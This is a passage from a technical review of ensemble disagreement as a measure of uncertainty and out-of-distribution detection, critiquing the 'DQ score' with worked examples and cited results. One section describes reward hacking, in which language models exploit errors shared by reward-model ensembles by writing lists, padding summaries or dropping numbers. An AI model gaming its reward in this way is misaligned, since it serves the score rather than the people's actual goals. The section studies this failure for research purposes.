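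- Two random networks disagree if one predicts A and the other B, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- A random network is wrong with probability 1 − q on the images that show A, and with probability q on those that show B. Its error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

The two quantities are equal for every q, so they are equal over the whole test set. For example, if q is 0.9, both are 0.18.

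This result is about pairs of members, while IDD compares each member with the ensemble, but the same assumption supports IDD. When q is 0.9, the majority label is A, 10% of the networks differ from it, and that label is wrong on 10% of those images. If there are two classes and very many members, and the ensemble uses the majority label, 1 − IDD would therefore equal the ensemble's accuracy. With more classes, this requires the winning label's share of the votes to match how often that label is right.

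The calibration assumption rules out unanimous errors. If all members give an image the same label, q is 1 or 0, and calibration requires that label to be right. In the example with mislabeled hooks, all members label 40% of the test images as hammers, but half of those images show hooks. Disagreement on those images is zero, and the error rate is 50%. We can't use the equality to test whether members share errors, because it depends on the assumption that they are never unanimously wrong.

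Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, make the related objection that testers need true labels to check the calibration, and with those labels they can count the errors directly. They also point out that the result doesn't depend on having an ensemble. Jiang and colleagues use "disagreement" to mean the error rate that a model's own probabilities imply, and a single calibrated network could supply the same estimate.

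Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels but suggest that calibration can probably be assumed on ID data. The evidence is mixed. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on ID images. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement can help predict error even where calibration doesn't explain why.

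Calibration was also worse in smaller ensembles. For networks with different random starts, Jiang and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.10 with 100 members, 0.28 with five and 0.45 with two. Most ensembles in the industrial parts study had eight members, so they are unlikely to come close to the ideal case.

Estimating accuracy without labels is useful for monitoring a deployed system, but a tester computing a DQ score usually has labels for the ID set, as Thuy and Benoit did. In their results, the deep and batch ensembles had the lowest IDD and the highest accuracy. But the MIMO ensemble made more than twice as many errors as the deep ensemble, yet its IDD was only slightly higher.

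### How often models share errors

The figures of Jiang and colleagues also imply that more than half of each network's errors were on images that a similar network also got wrong. Each network was wrong on 33.7% of images, so two of them would disagree on 67.4% if they were never wrong on the same image. Each image that both get wrong lowers this total by two images if they give the same wrong label and by one if they give different ones. The networks disagreed on only 30.7%, so both must have been wrong on at least 18% of the images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 11%.

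Models from different makers share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of language models to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
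| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. If this is also true of image classifiers, improving the members would leave fewer errors, but a measure of disagreement would miss a larger proportion of them.

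Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models can also appear to share an error when the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines this problem for questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty reference answers were not the main reason the models erred on the same questions and in the same direction.

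Shared errors also limit what a vote can correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%, but its lead over the vote is weaker evidence of shared errors, because a vote can also score below its best member when many of the others are poor.

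Adding members doesn't solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a standard statistical model of correlated errors, an ensemble's error rate stays above a fixed level however many members it has. In that model, each member's error depends partly on a difficulty shared by all members and partly on random factors specific to that member. If every member is wrong 20% of the time and the shared difficulty accounts for half of the variance, a majority vote of infinitely many members is still wrong about 12% of the time.

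The entropy of the average prediction still reveals some unanimous errors, because members can agree on a label without being confident in it. Bernardino and Aparicio simulated a reviewer who could check only 10% of a classifier's decisions. The reviewer caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors when choosing decisions by disagreement alone than when choosing them by entropy. Neither signal would help with the mislabeled hooks, because every member would confidently call them hammers.

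### Replacing agreement with accuracy

An obvious repair is to put the ensemble's ID accuracy, A, in place of 1 − IDD:

2 · A · OODD / (A + OODD)

This puts the two ensembles from the start of the section in the right order. It also removes the penalty for disagreement that corrects errors. But it creates a new problem, which a third ensemble illustrates. Its average prediction is 98% accurate, but its members are weak and often differ from it:

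| Ensemble | ID accuracy | IDD | OODD | DQ₁ | Score with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimously wrong on 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.571 | 0.533 |
| Accurate, members agree | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Accurate, members disagree | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.568 |

The third ensemble disagrees as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, so its average disagreement can't be used to tell them apart. The original DQ₁ reflects this, but the repaired score ranks the third ensemble equal to the second. IDD is a poor measure of accuracy but a reasonable measure of how often familiar images cause false alarms.

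A harmonic mean of all three quantities, A, 1 − IDD and OODD, would give 0.632, 0.661 and 0.578, which correctly ranks the second ensemble first. However, it again penalizes disagreement that corrects errors, and it needs two weights instead of one.

Accuracy also has only a weak effect on both versions. Suppose two ensembles each have an OODD of 0.20 and have the accuracies of the deep and MIMO ensembles, 98.53% and 96.63%. With accuracy in place of 1 − IDD, they score 0.3325 and 0.3314. The less accurate ensemble would match the other's score if its OODD rose by about 0.0008, equivalent to each member disagreeing on two or three more of the 3,000 OOD images. It would still make 29 more errors on the 1,500 in-distribution images.

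Changing the in-distribution term also doesn't fix any weakness of OODD. For example, a single network would still score zero. Metrics that count correct accepted predictions avoid this problem by using whatever uncertainty value the system provides.

A simpler fix is to leave accuracy out of the formula and set a minimum accuracy instead. If Thuy and Benoit had required every ensemble to be at least as accurate as the single network, they would have excluded the snapshot and MIMO ensembles before computing any DQ scores. In the example with mislabeled hooks, a minimum accuracy of 95% would exclude the first ensemble, however well its members agreed.

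## Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Thuy and Benoit use OODD, the other term of the DQ score, to indicate how well an ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs. But OODD is an average, so a good detector and a poor one can have the same value.

### Equal scores, unequal detection

Suppose two ensembles of ten members behave identically on familiar images. On 10% of these images, half of the members differ from the ensemble's label, and on the rest all members agree, so IDD is 0.05. The ensembles differ only on unfamiliar images:

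| Ensemble | Disagreement on OOD images | OODD | DQ₁ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.4 on every image | 0.40 | 0.563 | 0.90 |
| Uneven | 0.8 on half, 0 on the other half | 0.40 | 0.563 | 0.725 |

In the even ensemble, every unfamiliar image has more disagreement than 90% of the familiar ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. In the uneven ensemble, half of the unfamiliar images rank above every familiar one. The other half tie with 90% of the familiar images and rank below the rest, so the AUROC is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (0.9 · 0.5) = 0.725. No choice of β can separate the two ensembles, because each term of the score is the same for both.

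When images are ranked by disagreement, an unfamiliar image on which all members agree can at best tie with a familiar one. If this happens on a share u of the unfamiliar images, the AUROC of disagreement can't exceed 1 − u/2. OODD constrains u only loosely. With eight confident members and five classes, an OODD of 0.20 is possible with any u from 0 to 0.73, so the highest possible AUROC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1. A tester can compute the AUROC of disagreement from the same stored predictions as the DQ score.

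The DQ score also depends on the size of the disagreements, whereas AUROC depends only on their order. If every disagreement in the even ensemble were half as large, its AUROC would still be 0.90, but its DQ₁ would fall to 0.33. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports a real case with CIFAR-100 as familiar data and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar data. A lightweight ensemble had lower epistemic uncertainty than a deep ensemble, but the two detected unfamiliar images almost equally well.

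Dividing the OOD average by the ID average doesn't solve the problem. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a five-member ensemble trained on intensive-care records had to recognize records of newborns. The measure with the largest ratio (2.72) had a slightly lower AUROC (0.750) than the other two epistemic measures (0.752 and 0.753).

AUROC has limits too. If a factory can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of familiar images, its threshold must be at least 0.5. At that threshold, the even ensemble flags none of the unfamiliar images, while the uneven one flags half. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) also criticize AUROC because two detectors can both have a perfect AUROC even if one leaves a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs and the other leaves almost none, which makes the second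 detector's threshold hard to set.

Their alternative, AUTC, averages the rates of false alarms and missed warnings over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For any uncertainty score between 0 and 1, the average false-alarm rate is the score's mean on ID inputs, and the average miss rate is one minus its mean on OOD inputs. For label disagreement, AUTC is therefore (IDD + 1 − OODD)/2, or one minus the arithmetic mean of the two DQ terms. It is 0.325 for both ensembles above, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

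### Disagreement and detection on house numbers

Zamyatin and colleagues measured disagreement and detection in the same experiment. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as unfamiliar images. Each ensemble had four members, or four random passes for MC Dropout. Disagreement here is the entropy difference, not the share of differing labels. The values are means over five seeds with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the DQ computed from the two disagreements, rescaled as in the earlier calculation for the deep ensemble.

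| Method | AUROC | Disagreement, ID | Disagreement, OOD | DQ₁ from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.924 ± 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.277 ± 0.032 | 0.33 |
| MC Dropout | 0.884 ± 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.122 ± 0.016 | 0.16 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.010 ± 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Single network | 0.893 ± 0.024 | none | none | 0 |

The deep ensemble has the most disagreement and the best detection. Its AUROC interval slightly overlaps the single network's, but the difference is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. Among the other three methods, disagreement doesn't predict detection. MC Dropout has twelve times as much disagreement on house numbers as BatchEnsemble, yet their AUROCs are indistinguishable from each other and from the single network's.

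This is possible because Zamyatin and colleagues computed AUROC from the confidence of the averaged prediction, not from disagreement. The table therefore shows that an ensemble's disagreement poorly predicts how well its confidence detects unfamiliar images, but not how well disagreement itself would detect them. In another example, a variant of BatchEnsemble that rescales the network's image filters directly had an AUROC of 0.911 ± 0.013, close to the deep ensemble's, with less than a sixth of the disagreement (0.043 ± 0.008). Its members were individually less certain, which affects confidence without making them differ.

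Zamyatin and colleagues ran the handwritten-digit test mentioned earlier to find out why BatchEnsemble's members disagreed so little. The members gave nearly identical predictions, even for pictures of clothing, and their weights were also nearly the same, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Members of a deep ensemble differed clearly in both predicted labels and weights.

Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that the way the ensemble is built limits its diversity. Its members differ only by two vectors per layer, so they can reach only a tiny fraction of the weight combinations open to independent networks. This doesn't settle how diverse their predictions are, because small changes in weights can produce large changes in predictions.

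They attribute much of the gap between their results and Wen and colleagues' better ones to scale. Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data, rather than 75. But size can't explain why the batch ensemble matched the deep ensemble in the industrial parts study, where the network was less than a hundredth the size of ResNet-18. Longer training (300 passes), simpler images and the larger number of members are more plausible reasons.

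The starting values of the member vectors may also matter. Zamyatin and colleagues drew them from a bell curve around 1, so the members began fairly similar. Wen and colleagues found that random plus and minus signs often produced more diversity. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tried starting vectors at right angles to each other, to make the members less alike, but found no benefit over random signs.

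### The dispute over diversity

Two papers from 2022 challenged the intuitive case for treating disagreement as a warning of unfamiliar inputs. The intuition is that training makes the ensemble's members give similar answers near the training data but leaves them free to differ elsewhere.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* examines ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Their members' predictions varied more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, the difference was either only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen mainly because each network had become less certain, which can also be seen from a single network's uncertainty.

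Disagreement may still be useful as a warning, but it adds little to the members' own uncertainty. The tests covered only covariate shift, such as blurred images or new photographs of the same classes, so they don't show what happens when a factory starts making a new part.

Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested semantic shift in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tried to detect images from nine other collections, including plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise. One of their scores, energy, is minus the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each output before the softmax. Higher values suggest an unfamiliar image.

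| Uncertainty value | Networks | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty | 5 | 83.46 |
| Entropy | 1 | 85.98 |
| Average of the members' entropies | 5 | 88.07 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 5 | 88.21 |
| Energy | 1 | 88.56 |
| Average of the members' energies | 5 | 90.16 |

Epistemic uncertainty, the measure of disagreement, was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than the entropy of one network. On the plants and animals it scored 81.97%, against 89.64% for the single network's entropy. Adding it to the members' average entropy, which gives the entropy of the averaged prediction, improved the mean by only 0.14 points.

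Xia and Bouganis explain that an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is high only when its members are confident in different answers, and that members are often unsure on unfamiliar images. Suppose two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on an unfamiliar image, and 0.99 and 0.70 on a familiar one. Epistemic uncertainty is 0.03 bits for the unfamiliar image and 0.14 bits for the familiar one, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Total uncertainty ranks them correctly, with 1 bit for the unfamiliar image and 0.62 bits for the familiar one.

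The exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because a network classifies them confidently and wrongly. Epistemic uncertainty did best there. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the individual ensemble members were more confident on these images, which left more room for disagreement.

They still found ensembles better than single networks, but for a different reason. Each network fails to detect a different set of unfamiliar images, so averaging the networks' uncertainty values cancels some of the failures. This requires the members to make different detection errors, and OODD doesn't measure whether they do.

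Their result doesn't directly apply to the DQ score, because label disagreement doesn't require confidence. In the two-member example, the labels differ on the unfamiliar image and agree on the familiar one, so label disagreement correctly ranks the unfamiliar image as more uncertain. But many unfamiliar images cause no disagreement.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, built a successful detector from diversity. For each class, their score takes the highest probability that any member gives it, and then adds these values up. If five members are certain and agree, the sum is 1, and if they all choose different classes, it is 5. They trained ensembles of five on ImageNet and tested them on two collections of unfamiliar classes:

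| Ensemble | Uncertainty value | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | confidence | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Deep ensemble | confidence of the average | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Deep ensemble | diversity | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Members with different training settings | diversity | 0.926 | 0.889 |
| Members trained to disagree on hard images | diversity | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The same diversity score was little better than chance with the deep ensemble and the best of all with the ensemble trained to disagree. But that ensemble had a modest advantage over the single network, and it was less accurate on familiar images (82.9% versus 85.4%).

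On OpenImages, the deep ensemble's five members predicted an average of 1.23 different labels per image, so they must have been unanimous on at least 77% of these unfamiliar images. By the bound above, the AUROC of label disagreement could not have exceeded 0.615. This is an unusually hard case for disagreement, because the members shared the same fixed pretrained layers and differed only in the last two, which were trained separately. Fully independent networks would probably disagree more.

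### How the results can coexist

Whether diversity helps depends partly on what it is compared with. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) both report that the entropy difference detects OOD inputs better than the other epistemic measures they compared. Xia and Bouganis compared it with total uncertainty and with single networks, so their finding and that of the 2025 papers can both be correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* also warns that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift.

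A newer result is harder to reconcile with theirs. *probly* reports that, with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, the epistemic uncertainty of a deep ensemble was clearly better than a single network at detecting textures, plants and animals. A single network has no entropy difference, so the comparison depends on which uncertainty value is used for it. The two studies also used different ranges of familiar classes. Together, they suggest that disagreement can be a good detector on large collections of images, but doesn't reliably beat a single network.

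The results of Rubinstein and colleagues show that how the members are trained matters at least as much. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) adds evidence from aerial images. Training the members of a computationally efficient ensemble to disagree lowered the false positive rate at 95% recall from 20.16% to 12.59% on one collection and from 17.49% to 11.21% on another. The detection score was the entropy of the averaged prediction, so the extra diversity improved detection even though disagreement wasn't itself the score. The gains were smaller with a second type of network.

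*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why training has so much influence. In one experiment, labels in a region without training data depended on a hidden coin toss, and the training data contained no information about the result. The true epistemic uncertainty there was 0.368 nats. Measured disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, because they all learned the same best guess of 50/50. By the end of training, disagreement no longer indicated the uncertainty, although the entropy of a 50/50 prediction would.

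Young also analyzes linear models that have more weights than training examples. The variance between members at an input is α² times the squared length of the part of the input that lies in directions the training data never covered. The programmer chooses α, which is the size of the random starting weights. Doubling α quadruples the variance everywhere, but it doesn't change the order of the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same. In this setting, disagreement identifies unfamiliar inputs, but its average size reflects the programmer's choice of α more than the quality of detection. This is a bigger problem for a score like DQ than for disagreement as a detector.

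Larger models may disagree even less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proves that if each member is itself an ensemble, the epistemic uncertainty between members approaches zero as those inner ensembles grow. The paper demonstrates this with random forests, which average many decision trees, and suggests that a large neural network may itself act like an ensemble.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a more basic objection. Epistemic uncertainty concerns which of the known labels is right, not whether the input belongs to any of them. With enough training data, it could disappear while unfamiliar inputs continued to arrive. Disagreement therefore can't guarantee detection, though it could still correlate usefully with unfamiliarity. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that total entropy, an alternative measure, can also mislead because it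 is high for familiar but ambiguous images too.

### Why single networks score zero

A single network always agrees with itself, so its OODD is 0 and its DQ score is 0 for every positive β. This is true whether its confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly or is useless. Thuy and Benoit accurately describe the zero as a lack of diversity, but on a chart of DQ scores it looks like the worst possible result.

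The experiments above show how misleading that is. In the study by Zamyatin and colleagues, the single network detected house numbers about as well as MC Dropout and BatchEnsemble. In Xia and Bouganis's study, the energy of one network beat the epistemic uncertainty of a five-network ensemble by about five percentage points, and narrowly beat the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction. Rubinstein and colleagues' single network had an AUROC of 0.958 on iNaturalist, the same as the deep ensemble achieved using its confidence.

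A better comparison uses each system's best uncertainty value and measures how well it separates the same familiar and unfamiliar images. If the single network then scores lower, as it did against the deep ensemble on house numbers, the reason is that it separates the images less well. The DQ score is better left blank for a single network, whose disagreement Zamyatin and colleagues marked as not applicable.

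### Mistakes that every member shares

Disagreement doesn't reveal an unfamiliar input when all ensemble members make the same mistake on it. The best-documented example comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. As it does so, its answers become less and less like those the reward model was trained on, so the language model's training creates a distribution shift for the reward model.

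An ensemble of reward models could help if its members made different errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar answers but often disagreed on new ones. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

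This diversity was useful. Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The judge had learned from the same human preferences as the models it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate judge, a language model without that training, also favored the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking when the developers used the reward models to train their language model.

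Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five reward hacks that the ensembles did not prevent. A language model trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists. One trained to summarize well doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the source. One trained to be factual wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Models trained with individual members and with the whole ensemble behaved similarly.

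Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for disagreement, but this can't stop a hack that all members reward. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 1 and an individual part with variance 1. Averaging five members reduces the individual variance to 0.2 but leaves the shared variance at 1, so the total is 1.2. The members' disagreement reflects only the individual part, so an uncertainty estimate based on it would be 0.2, a sixth of the true value.

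Two newer papers describe the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with n suitable reward models whose errors are unbiased, the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but that shared mistakes remain. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates whether reward hacking exists from when averaging can reduce it. It also cites earlier work by Gleave and Irving, who used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose new training examples and did no better than with random choices. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

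Pretraining members with different seeds made them more diverse but didn't remove their shared mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may make the same extrapolation error. If people slightly prefer longer summaries, for example, every member may learn that longer is better and give a high reward to a bad, very long summary, though the exact rewards may differ.

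The same can happen in a classifier. If a new part has a long handle, every member may confidently call it a hammer. OODD would be low if the test set contained many such parts, but a high OODD on other parts would not show that the ensemble can recognize this one as unfamiliar.

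## Choosing the unfamiliar test set and the risk of optimising the score

The tester chooses the OOD test set, and this choice changes what a high DQ score means. Disagreement is a useful warning on new parts, but on known parts under new lamps the members can all be right. They then all agree, so OODD is 0 and the DQ score is 0 for every positive β.

### When the members can still be right

Suppose half of the images in an OOD set show new parts and half show known parts under new lamps. Two ensembles each have an IDD of 0.01, and their members disagree to the same extent on the new parts. The robust ensemble and all its members label every relit part correctly. The fragile ensemble mislabels some relit parts, and its members often make different mistakes.

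| Ensemble | Disagreement, new parts | Disagreement, relit parts | OODD | DQ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.333 |
| Fragile | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.460 |

The fragile ensemble gets the higher score only because it copes worse with the lamps.

On relit parts, accuracy limits disagreement. A member can differ from the ensemble's label only if at least one of the two labels is wrong, so OODD can't exceed the ensemble's error rate plus the members' average error rate. With error rates of 5% and 7%, OODD is at most 0.12 and DQ₁ at most 0.214. On new parts, both error rates are 100%, so their sum no longer restricts OODD.

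Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, argue that a system should reject inputs because it would probably mislabel them, not because they come from another distribution. They want one rejection rule to cover errors on ID inputs, on unknown classes and on known classes in changed conditions. Even a perfect OOD detector would accept the ID images that the classifier mislabels, and it might reject parts under new lighting that the classifier labels correctly. A factory may still want an alert when its lighting changes, but it can issue one without withholding labels.

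Under covariate shift, agreement between networks is often evidence of accuracy. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of networks on in-distribution (ID) test sets and on shifted, out-of-distribution (OOD) sets with the same classes. They rescaled all values with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, then plotted each network's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy and each pair's OOD agreement against its ID agreement. Where the accuracies fell on a line, so did the agreements, and the two lines nearly coincided.

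| Shifted set | Slope, accuracy | R², accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.857 | 0.997 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.411 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from other hospitals) | 0.373 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.226 |

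A tester can fit the agreement line without any OOD labels and use it to estimate OOD accuracy. For a network with 76% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimate of 66% on ImageNetV2, while the line through the real accuracies gives 64%. Where the relationship held, Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. The relationship failed on the wildlife and tissue images, but the agreement line also fit poorly there, which can warn the tester.

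The relationship between agreement and accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the calibration that Jiang and colleagues used to explain why disagreement matches error on ID data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports rank correlations between the two of 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and 0.979 on RxRx1. Calibration was poor on both datasets, and worse on RxRx1.

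On sets like these, a higher OODD usually goes with lower accuracy, so the DQ score tends to favor the worse ensemble. It is better to report accuracy for covariate shift and compute the DQ score only on new classes.

### Near and far sets

Among new classes, a tool shaped like the air gun would be near OOD for the factory's classifier, and a photograph of a street would be far OOD. Li and colleagues found that adding a specialized OOD score to softmax confidence helped clearly on far sets but only marginally on near sets.

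*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap with SDDE, a method that trains ensemble members to rely on different regions of an image. On ImageNet, SDDE's AUROC was higher than a deep ensemble's on far sets (86.0% against 82.7%) but barely higher on near sets (75.3% against 75.0%). An average would suggest a moderate gain on both. Near sets are not always harder, though. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the deep ensemble's AUROC was 82.6% on near sets and 80.6% on far ones.

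Pooling near and far images makes the DQ score depend on how many of each the tester collected. Suppose an ensemble has an IDD of 0.01, and an OODD of 0.10 on 500 near images and 0.50 on 2,500 far ones. Its DQ₁ is 0.18 on the near set, 0.66 on the far set and 0.60 on the pooled set. A reader who sees only the pooled score can't tell that the ensemble shows little uncertainty on new parts that resemble known ones. Such parts are probably the most likely new parts in a factory. A tester should report IDD once, and OODD and the DQ score separately for each set.

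The label "near" needs checking too. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, the near set of satellite images contains classes that overlap in meaning with the training classes, so agreement among the members may be correct for some of those images.

### Known classes in the unfamiliar set

Many standard OOD sets contain trained classes by accident. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet classifiers, and counted those that show an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

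| OOD set | Images showing a trained class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps are in the class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others occur by chance, as when a picture of the sky includes a plane.

This contamination penalizes better classifiers. In one picture of an empty desert road, a strong network confidently recognized a pole, which is a trained class, and this counted as a failure to detect an OOD image. A weaker network recognized nothing and got credit for its low confidence. On Species, more than 85% of a strong detector's apparent false positives contained a trained class.

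Trained classes in the OOD images can lower OODD substantially. Suppose the members of an ensemble disagree at a rate of 0.01 on images that show trained classes, in either test set, and 0.40 on all other images. If 59.5% of the OOD images show trained classes, as in Places, OODD is 0.17 instead of 0.40, and DQ₁ falls from 0.57 to 0.29. The score would fall less for an ensemble that failed to recognize the trained classes in the OOD images.

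Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a clean and difficult OOD set without looking at every image. They did this for their own set, NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Reviewers saw a network's five most likely labels beside each picture as a reminder of what to look for, but they made the decisions themselves and also removed ambiguous images. Removing the images on which the tested ensemble agrees would be quicker, but it would automatically raise OODD, because it would also remove the new objects that the ensemble fails to detect.

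### How weak members raise the score

Even with a clean test set, the DQ score is a poor target for optimization. Suppose an ensemble has eight equally good members, an IDD of 0.01 and an OODD of 0.20. We then replace two members with weak ones that differ from the ensemble on 15% of ID images and 60% of OOD images, and assume the ensemble's labels stay the same.

| | IDD | OODD | DQ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
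| Eight good members | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.333 |
| Six good and two weak members | 0.045 | 0.30 | 0.457 |

The score rises by more than a third, although the ensemble's accuracy hasn't changed and two of its members have become much worse. If the ensemble is 98.5% accurate on familiar images, each weak member is at most 86.5% accurate. The weak members also cause false alarms. On up to 36% of familiar images, at least one member now differs from the ensemble, compared with at most 8% before.

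By the tie formula given earlier, the ensemble with weak members scores higher at every β above 0.15, so lowering β helps only below that value. A search over hundreds of training settings that keeps the one with the highest DQ₁ could therefore select a setting that produces a few bad members.

Something similar happened when Dereka and colleagues tested Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP), an older method that rewards differences between the members' predictions. On ImageNet, the members' average error rate was 34.6% with ADP and 25.4% in a deep ensemble, but the two ensembles' error rates were almost equal (24.9% and 24.8%). Their detection AUROCs were also within 0.3 points of each other on both near and far sets.

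Given these error rates, IDD must have been at least 0.097 with ADP and at least 0.006 in the deep ensemble. If both were at these minimums, an OODD of 0.205 with ADP would be enough to beat a deep ensemble with an OODD of 0.20.

Members can also become more diverse by moving in opposite directions. If the two models in the earlier example change their estimates of the part's weight from 3 kg and 5 kg to 1 kg and 7 kg, the mean is still 4 kg, but the diversity rises from 1 to 9. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that networks learn to do this when they are trained together to minimize the ensemble's loss, because diversity lowers that loss. The extra diversity didn't carry over to new images. All eight of their jointly trained ImageNet ensembles were less accurate than independently trained ones. With five ResNet-18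 networks, for example, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 62.7%.

### Training members to disagree

Some training methods reward disagreement between networks, but only on chosen inputs. Two methods from 2022 use unlabeled images from outside the training distribution for this. Both address the problem that more than one rule can fit the training data. If every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network can learn the background instead of the animal. Independently trained networks will often all learn the same easy rule.

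Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains one network normally and then a second one that must fit the same training data but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabeled images. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the class one of them predicts, the penalty is

−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

D-BAT's penalty for agreement is 1.71 if both networks give the class a probability of 0.9, and 0.20 if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. In an experiment with colored digits, color predicted the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. An ordinary network classified 12.3% of the test digits correctly, and the better of two D-BAT networks classified 90.2% correctly.

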